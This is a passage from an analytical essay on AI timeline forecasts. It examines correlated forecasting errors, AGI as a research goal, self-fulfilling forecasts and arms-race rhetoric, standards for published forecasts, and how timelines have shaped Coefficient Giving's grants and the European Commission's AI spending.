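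Most real cases fall in between. If r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, then the average of n forecasts is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average of ten forecasts is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones. Using a thousand forecasts raises that number only to just under two, because averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasters share.

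*Deference on AI timelines* provides some direct evidence that people borrow their timelines from others. It reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two forums named the people whose views they relied on most. Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Anyone could take part, so the sample may not represent even those forums. Still, people who relied on Cotra's original report would have inherited its low estimate of algorithmic progress.

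Experts' AI timelines also affect forecasts about other subjects. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when computers might have minds of their own, some participants said other experts' AI timelines had influenced their answers.

Relying on others is often sensible, since nobody has time to check every model. Ten forecasters may all reasonably use METR's chart because it is the best measurement available, but a reader would be wrong to count it as ten separate pieces of evidence. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that people say where their numbers come from, for instance that they simply trust Cotra or that they spent half an hour putting their own figures into her model. A commenter on Ord's essay tries to avoid double counting by stating probabilities close to those they would hold without considering other people's views.

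Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them wrong in the same direction. Yet they seem to overlook this when they call the methods behind the shift towards earlier dates independent and give that shift the highest of three ratings for robustness. They give specific dates the lowest rating, which seems right.

### AGI as a research goal

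A forecast of when AGI will arrive can make AGI look like the natural goal of all AI research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that this goal makes it harder for researchers to choose good questions.

They argue, in part, that people who use the term "AGI" only seem to agree about what it means. OpenAI publicly defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports from December 2024, its agreement with Microsoft instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Researchers working towards one definition might make quite different choices from those working towards the other.

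Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that a vague goal lowers scientific standards. If nobody has said what would count as a failure, researchers can present almost any improvement as progress towards AGI. "General" is vague too. It can mean handling many tasks, handling unfamiliar ones, or accepting both text and images. A system might improve in one of these ways but not the others. Calling a system general also lets its developers put off deciding who it is for and what it should do well.

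Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry most about research that never gets done. Money and prestige can make a field commit to one approach for reasons unrelated to its merit, as when AI companies invested in hand-written expert systems while neural networks were neglected for decades. Work on AGI needs enormous computing power, which gives a few companies a lot of influence over what everyone studies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer that the field pursue many specific goals, divide computing power more evenly among them, and give a larger role to other disciplines and the people AI affects.

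The main reply is that researchers can keep AGI as a goal if they define it better. A team at Google DeepMind has proposed levels of AGI, somewhat like the levels used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work might solve some of the problems. But they argue that people like AGI as a goal because it unites the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that no definition will remove the hype now attached to the word.

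Their examples show that AI research can narrow for bad reasons, but they are weaker evidence that the pursuit of AGI is the cause. Expert systems were mostly commercial programs for narrow tasks, so research narrowed around them without AGI as the goal. Researchers would probably chase top benchmark scores even without that goal. The same general-purpose models now do well in mathematics, programming and computer security, so building general systems has worked as engineering, whatever its effect on the science.

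### Quick projects and slow ones

Short timelines may also change which projects people choose. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years has little reason to start a five-year PhD. Ord thinks people working on AI safety and governance probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as writing books, founding research fields and training students.

Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, roughly the time it takes for a book to be planned, written, published and widely read. If the book would be worthless if AI arrived first, that chance reduces its expected value by 20%. In general, if p is the chance that AI arrives first, a slow project that finishes in time must be worth 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as much as a quick one that is sure to do so for the two to have equal expected value. The multiple is 1.25 for Ord, 2 for someone whose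 median forecast is five years away, and 5 for someone who gives AI an 80% chance of arriving first.

Some slow projects meet even the highest of these thresholds. In 2009, for example, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But he accepts that work done now has an extra advantage because few people are working on AI safety yet. Overall, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

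A commenter on the essay thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines anyway. A world that resembles today's is easier to plan for, an early arrival would probably be more dangerous, and work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI comes later. Work aimed at a later arrival is less often useful if AI comes early, since a research field that matures in 2035 can't help with a crisis in 2028.

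Evidence that people have changed their plans is mostly anecdotal. Ord long thought there wasn't time for another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. One reader said that hearing him speak had helped with a major life decision. Ord sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but says it is hard to know what everyone is working on. Another commenter, by contrast, says that research on issues other than alignment almost never considers how to solve them if time is short.

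Counting research projects by length wouldn't settle this either, because coding agents make many projects faster, and the average length could fall even if nobody had read a forecast. It would be more informative to ask people, preferably when they choose a project, what they would choose if they expected advanced AI to arrive later.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the idea to AI. How people respond to AI will depend partly on what they believe about it and on what others tell them it means.

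Sarma and colleagues recount how the semiconductor industry came to base its plans on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep that pace. A forecast of early AGI could similarly attract money and talent, which would speed up progress.

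The comparison with Moore's law is limited, because suppliers could use a transistor target to work out roughly what to deliver and when, while researchers can't learn how to build AGI from a forecast of its arrival date. A forecast can lead companies to buy more chips, which would speed up progress to the extent that a lack of chips had been slowing it.

The greater worry is a race between countries. In 2024 a US congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has also argued that some regulation, such as limits on using copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in a race with China. The paper holds that no race to AGI had begun, despite the change in rhetoric.

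It is hard to know how much of this to blame on forecasts. *AI 2027*, which predicts such a race without recommending one, came out after the commission's advice and so can't have prompted it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came earlier and might have had some influence. But the two countries would probably compete over AI even if nobody published a date for AGI, because AI already has military and commercial uses.

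*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) suggests that timelines themselves often shift to suit funding cycles and competition between companies. Companies can argue for quick investment and light regulation if AGI always seems close and inevitable. This is a good reason to discount a chief executive's forecast, but it doesn't explain well why the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, since the project published its reasons each time.

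A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. If a warning persuades governments to slow AI development, advanced AI may not arrive by the forecast date, and the forecaster will look wrong because the warning worked. Keeping forecasts private wouldn't necessarily stop a race, since AI companies can see their own progress. It would mainly leave the public and smaller governments less prepared.

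### Standards for a published forecast

Most of these problems would be smaller if forecasters followed a few rules. They should define the event they are forecasting, give a range of dates with probabilities, and show how the dates change when the main assumptions do. They should also test their methods on data that nobody used to build them, keep a public, dated record of each version, and disclose any interest they have in the result. Sarma and colleagues recommend many of these practices, and some well-known forecasts already follow several of them.

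| Forecast | Standards met | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon trend | Defined measure, intervals, several starting years, old and revised figures | Intervals treat the human task times as exact |
| *AI 2027* timelines model, April 2025 | Defined milestone, wide range, public code | Fixed its most important growth assumption and skipped a check against past data |
| AI Futures Model, since December 2025 | Defined milestones, dates under rival assumptions, regular updates | In August 2026, gave under 4% to a speed-up its makers accepted in November |
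| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Exact definitions, comparison of question wordings, repeated questions | Respondents were decades too late on mathematics |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Detailed definition, ranges, scored short-term questions | A vote of the panel decides whether AGI has arrived |
| Anthropic's 2025 statement to the US government | A date | No clear probability, and a milestone that is hard to check |

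Meeting the standards doesn't make a forecast right, as the survey's mathematics forecast shows, but it makes errors easier to find and learn from.

Testing on new data is the hardest standard to meet, because the important events are years away. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months ahead, so that readers can give more weight to people and methods with good records. They cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most in both years. This result is a reason to choose forecasters by their record on AI instead of their general reputation.

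A forecast is also more useful if it shows what would change the date. Telling an official that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help the official decide whether a policy would raise or lower that chance. In 2020, the experts consulted by Gruetzemacher and colleagues ranked making forecasts useful for decisions among the top research priorities. Forecasters could start by giving separate dates with and without a deliberate slowdown.

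Disclosure has to cover the data behind a forecast as well as the forecaster. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Access to the problems doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but forecasters who used that score as their starting point needed to know about OpenAI's access.

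## How timeline forecasts affect philanthropic and public spending

A funder has to judge whether the work it pays for will finish in time to be useful. A foundation that expects advanced AI within five years may choose to fund a quick report for lawmakers rather than a university centre that takes a decade to build. A government planning data centres faces a similar choice, with far more money at stake.

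### Why a date matters to a funder

In an example with invented numbers, a quick project is worth 1 if advanced AI arrives after 2029 and nothing if it arrives sooner. A slow project is worth 3, but only if AI arrives after 2038. Two funders disagree only about timelines.

| | Chance of AI by end of 2029 | Chance of AI by end of 2038 | Expected value of quick project | Expected value of slow project |
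|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A | 35% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Funder B | 10% | 50% | 0.90 | 1.50 |

Each expected value is the project's value multiplied by the chance that AI arrives late enough. Funder A should pick the quick project and funder B the slow one.

Funder A's choice would change, though, if the 80% were 78%, because the slow project would then be worth 0.66 and be the better option. No timeline forecast is accurate to two percentage points, so A would be wise to put some money into both projects. B's choice is much less sensitive to forecast error, because the slow project remains the better option until the chance of AI by 2038 passes 70%.

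A funder can also act on a modest chance of early arrival. Suppose a $10 million project would prevent $200 million of harm if AI arrives by 2030, and would achieve nothing otherwise. At a 10% chance, the expected benefit is $20 million, twice the cost, even though the project will probably achieve nothing. At a 1% chance, the expected benefit is only $2 million. The funder needs to know whether the chance is nearer 10% or 1%, rather than the median arrival date, but that chance can be just as hard to estimate.

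### Open Philanthropy's bet in 2016

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a large funder of AI safety work, said only in an early review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that machines able to do most human cognitive work seemed plausible "some time this century". In May 2016 Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He had moderate confidence in that figure, and high confidence only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

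Karnofsky also said that without the forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of the organisation's focus areas, but a lower priority. Funders rarely say what they would have done with a different forecast, so this is unusually clear evidence that a timeline changed philanthropic priorities.

In a companion post also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that even a forecast of twenty years is reason for a philanthropist to act soon, because new research fields take so long to grow. The forecast also weakened an objection he had once found persuasive, that AI would change so much before it became transformative that early safety research would be useless.

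Karnofsky admitted the evidence was thin. The available trend lines mostly compared computers' processing power with the brain's, and he found them of little use. In the Müller and Bostrom survey, the median answer among the most-cited researchers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, but he thought people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which basic problems in AI remained unsolved. The list didn't look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error.

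Karnofsky's three advisers were all close friends of his and early in their careers, and he warned that they weren't a representative sample. To get outside opinions, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 other researchers and spoke with 25. Fewer of them were strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. Their absence weakened the check, because strong sceptics were the people he most needed to hear from. He listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

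Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10%. He was more skeptical of some other striking ideas, and gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% chance or less of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. His AI forecast now looks cautious beside most published ones, although the outcome won't be known until 2036 unless transformative AI arrives sooner.

### From biological anchors to a billion dollars a year

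Open Philanthropy asked for Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, which gave a median of about 2050, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, a page of passages from Astral Codex Ten. In *AMA*, an online question session from February 2021, Cotra described another project to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. This is the least useful dollar in a budget meant to protect the far future, and estimating its value helps a funder decide whether to spend now or save.

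By 2024 Cotra, who wrote the forecast, was leading the organisation's grants for technical AI safety, according to the introduction to a podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group. This doesn't show that the 2050 date decided any particular grant, and the link between forecast and grants is much less clear than the one Karnofsky described in 2016.

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* contends that Open Philanthropy's AI timelines were too late and did a lot of damage, because they controlled its funding and it promoted them at the expense of what the piece considers saner views. Its author presents this as a belief for readers to check. Most current forecasts are earlier, but Cotra's model still gave transformative AI about an 8% chance before 2030, and Karnofsky had thought a 10% chance over 20 years was enough to justify a major effort. Shortages of talent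 and of clear strategies also limited what the organisation could fund at first. An earlier date might have changed which projects it chose more than how much it spent.

Spending has grown very quickly since then, according to Coefficient Giving's late 2026 announcement, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
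| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI work in the first row, about as much as in all of 2025. The increase seems to have surprised the organisation. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By the spring, one of its job advertisements listed a budget of around $1 billion for AI safety and biological risks combined.

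Berger's letter shows how trends in AI progress can influence a funder's spending. He had spent most of his time at the organisation on health and wellbeing grants, and had begun each recent year half expecting AI progress to slow. He wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and cited Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's time horizons as signs of continued rapid progress. In a footnote, he conceded that bubbles form when people expect a rise to continue because it has continued so far.

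The later announcement gives shorter timelines as the first reason for spending more. The head of AI and biosecurity grants had come to expect advanced AI sooner after seeing rapid progress, AI agents that write code, and the revenue of AI companies. The second reason is that many new donors may soon enter the field, and organisations need time to hire before they can use the money well. Berger's letter adds that better AI models had made practical safety research easier. Shorter timelines therefore don't explain all of the roughly sixfold rise since 2024. The announcement also describes most of the work as worth doing even if AI arrives late.

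Short timelines have had a clearer effect on how the organisation works. One team now plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while other teams hedge across different dates. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The organisation approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Quick decisions make sense if the work may soon be too late to matter, but they leave less time to notice a bad idea.

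### Criticism of how the money is allocated

Many of the people who forecast AI, fund work on it or receive that funding know one another or have moved between these roles. Berger cited Epoch AI's index as evidence of fast progress, and Coefficient Giving has since renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four years. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, publishes timelines. Cotra wrote the funder's best-known forecast, then directed grants, and now works at METR. Amodei, one of Karnofsky's three advisers, now runs Anthropic.

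Forecasts from donor-funded organisations that study AI progress are not independent. Some of these organisations may have a financial incentive to give early dates, since their work probably looks more valuable to donors when advanced AI seems close.

If that incentive were strong, these forecasts should have been too early. But Cotra's date was too late, and in 2025 Epoch AI argued that the recent speed-up would fade from around mid-2026. Mistakes that forecasters share are a larger danger, and could make their dates too early or too late. Paying outsiders to look for flaws in the forecasts would be a better remedy than refusing to fund forecasters, because few other funders would pay for public measurements of AI progress.

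Other critics want charity to follow measured results, and object that AI safety has few to show. Coefficient Giving credits its grants for well-tested global health programmes with saving more than 100,000 lives, but it can't offer a comparable number for AI safety. Berger's example of success is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that received its first $250,000 grant in 2019. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. It reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. These figures are strong evidence that the programme produces safety researchers, but they don't show how much safer those researchers have made AI.

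Coefficient Giving has increased both its AI grants and its other giving. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. If those figures were exactly $1 billion and 50%, the AI work in the table's first row grew from about 25% of the total to 35%, and all other giving rose by about 30%. The organisation is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. GiveWell, which recommends charities on evidence of their cost-effectiveness, announced a new commitment from Coefficient Giving for 2026.

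Budgets for measured causes have not shrunk, so the claim that money is leaving them is wrong in that sense. But those budgets might have been larger if the organisation's staff had expected advanced AI to arrive in 2060. The extra money for AI safety could have bought bed nets or vaccines, and nobody outside the organisation can say how much of it would have.

AI timelines are starting to shape health grants. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10–30 million on global health "in an era of transformative AI", focused on poorer countries. The programme funds research, policy and similar work, and is explicitly not a call for new AI health tools.

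The funder's main defence is that a philanthropist should sometimes back an unlikely project with an enormous payoff, and that requiring measured results would rule out nearly all such projects. Karnofsky accepted a limit on this argument, writing that a funder needs positive grounds for its probability estimate and can't call a probability reasonably high just because it can't prove it very low. That is the right standard, but outsiders couldn't tell whether he had met it, because his figure rested on many undocumented conversations. The 2026 decision is easier to examine than the 2016 one because there are now published trend data and scored forecasts.

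### The European Commission and "next year"

Amodei's views entered discussion of a much larger budget in 2025. On 20 May, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU's next long-term budget that when the EU negotiated its current one, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She now expected it "already next year".

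In November, 73 scientists signed an open letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asking her to withdraw the claim (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later it had more than 200 signatories, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Shrishak and Birhane, who had both signed the letter.

The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints the letter. Its signatories wrote that the Commission, after a lengthy process, had disclosed that it based the claim on statements by Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". All three men run companies that sell AI or the chips it needs.

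Von der Leyen's comparison also mixes a change in expectations with a change in whom the Commission listened to. Her 2050 date is close to the one AI researchers gave in surveys in the 2010s, while "next year" came from executives. The researchers' own date had moved earlier too, but only to 2047 by the 2023 survey.

No one can say whether von der Leyen's forecast came true, because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed test. She could cite the hundreds of open problems in mathematics that AI solved in 2026, while her critics could cite the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent that year still fell short of professional standards on more than half of the freelance projects.

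The forecast plays a smaller role in the full speech than the dispute suggests. Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget, because the EU commits 90% of the current one in advance. She cited AI and natural disasters as examples of unpredictable change. She didn't use the forecast to announce an AI programme, and she said nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. A flexible budget is a sensible response to that uncertainty, and she could have made the same case with the wide range of dates in the researchers' surveys.

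The critics also warn that relying on technology executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate those executives' companies, according to The National (2025). Kris Shrishak, quoted by TechCentral.ie, said the Commission risked "wasting public funds". To support that claim, critics would need to identify spending that depended on the forecast.

Shrishak and Birhane's financial examples don't show that timeline forecasts affected spending. One is GPT@EC, the European Commission's own generative AI project, which should cost about €7 million over three years. The case for it depends on whether today's tools help staff do their jobs, which a later date for AGI wouldn't change. The other is the nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. Those payments began years before the speech.

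Poor sourcing in EU speeches about AI also affects claims other than timelines. In September 2025 the EU's research commissioner said AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. Science|Business found that the figure apparently came from a preprint retracted months earlier, and a Commission spokesperson didn't deny it. In both cases, checking where the number came from could have caught the problem.

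### Public programmes that mention AGI

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published a month before the speech, is more directly connected to spending. Shrishak and Birhane quote its statement that the next generation of leading models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). The plan includes "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*, based on an advance copy, reported that these would support models edging towards AGI.

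The European Commission proposed up to five gigafactories and said an initiative called InvestAI would mobilise €20 billion for them. "Mobilise" can include private investment, so taxpayers would not necessarily pay the full amount. Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* that by November 2026 the plan had grown to seven gigafactories for about €30 billion.

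The plan therefore shows that expected progress towards AGI was part of the official case. But the quoted sentence gives no arrival date, and the Commission also justifies the plan on grounds of security, democracy and technological sovereignty. Those reasons could persuade someone who thinks AGI is a century away that Europe should have its own computing centres. Nobody has shown how many gigafactories the Commission would have proposed without the prospect of AGI.

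In the same plan, the EU has budgeted €10 billion for 2021 to 2027 for smaller "AI factories" built around its public supercomputers. The European Commission says these will help start-ups, universities and industry use AI in areas such as health, manufacturing and climate. Those benefits don't depend on AGI, so critics of timelines shouldn't count the €10 billion as spending driven by AGI forecasts.

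In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That proposal would make little sense to anyone who thought AGI was many decades away. But it was advice to Congress, which isn't evidence that the government spent money on the programme.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Governments have cut funding for AI research after unfavourable reports on it. According to Muehlhauser, the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects after a 1966 advisory report found no prospect of machine translation for general scientific text. In the 1970s the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of the Lighthill report, a critical review. Historians disagree about how severe the wider downturn was, and one argues that the promise of useful applications kept total funding up.

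Ambitious plans can also prompt rivals to start their own. In 1981, Japan announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded with a research consortium.

Karnofsky worried that drawing attention to AI risk early could produce exaggerated news stories and premature regulation, which might turn AI researchers against safety work. He therefore planned to commit mostly senior staff time in the first year, consult widely before making large grants, and then review the decision. This plan would have lost little money if the forecast had soon looked wrong.

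Waiting also has a drawback, because money can't produce an experienced research field at short notice. MATS took years to grow from five fellows to its present size. If Open Philanthropy had waited for clear proof that advanced AI was close, it would have had fewer trained people to fund in 2026. Berger says the early grants were highly speculative at the time, and his examples are successes that the funder picked in hindsight, so they don't show that early grants usually succeed.

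A funder that expects advanced AI to arrive later has more reason to invest in growth. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that money can earn returns and researchers can train other researchers, and that the effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, resources take about three to seven years to double, so they wouldn't double even once if AI arrived in two years. Over fifteen years, growth of 10% a year would quadruple them. This is a reason to save some money, and a stronger reason to pay for training early, since people have to enter a field before they can teach others.

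For grants of a few years, acting too early usually does less harm than acting too late. The funder loses some money that could have done good elsewhere, perhaps by saving lives, but it can reconsider at each renewal. This holds only while the amounts are modest. Spending a billion dollars a year would be a much larger loss if advanced AI turned out to be decades away, and organisations that had tripled their staff would find it painful to shrink.

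Large public projects need stronger evidence because they are harder to reverse. A gigafactory takes years to build, and its chips will be out of date long before the building is. It also needs a lot of electricity. Shrishak and Birhane note that data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the electricity in the area around Dublin in 2023. A government could lower the risk by building in stages, adding each new centre only if there is enough demand for the last. This would lose some time if AGI came early, but would leave fewer half-empty buildings if AGI came late.
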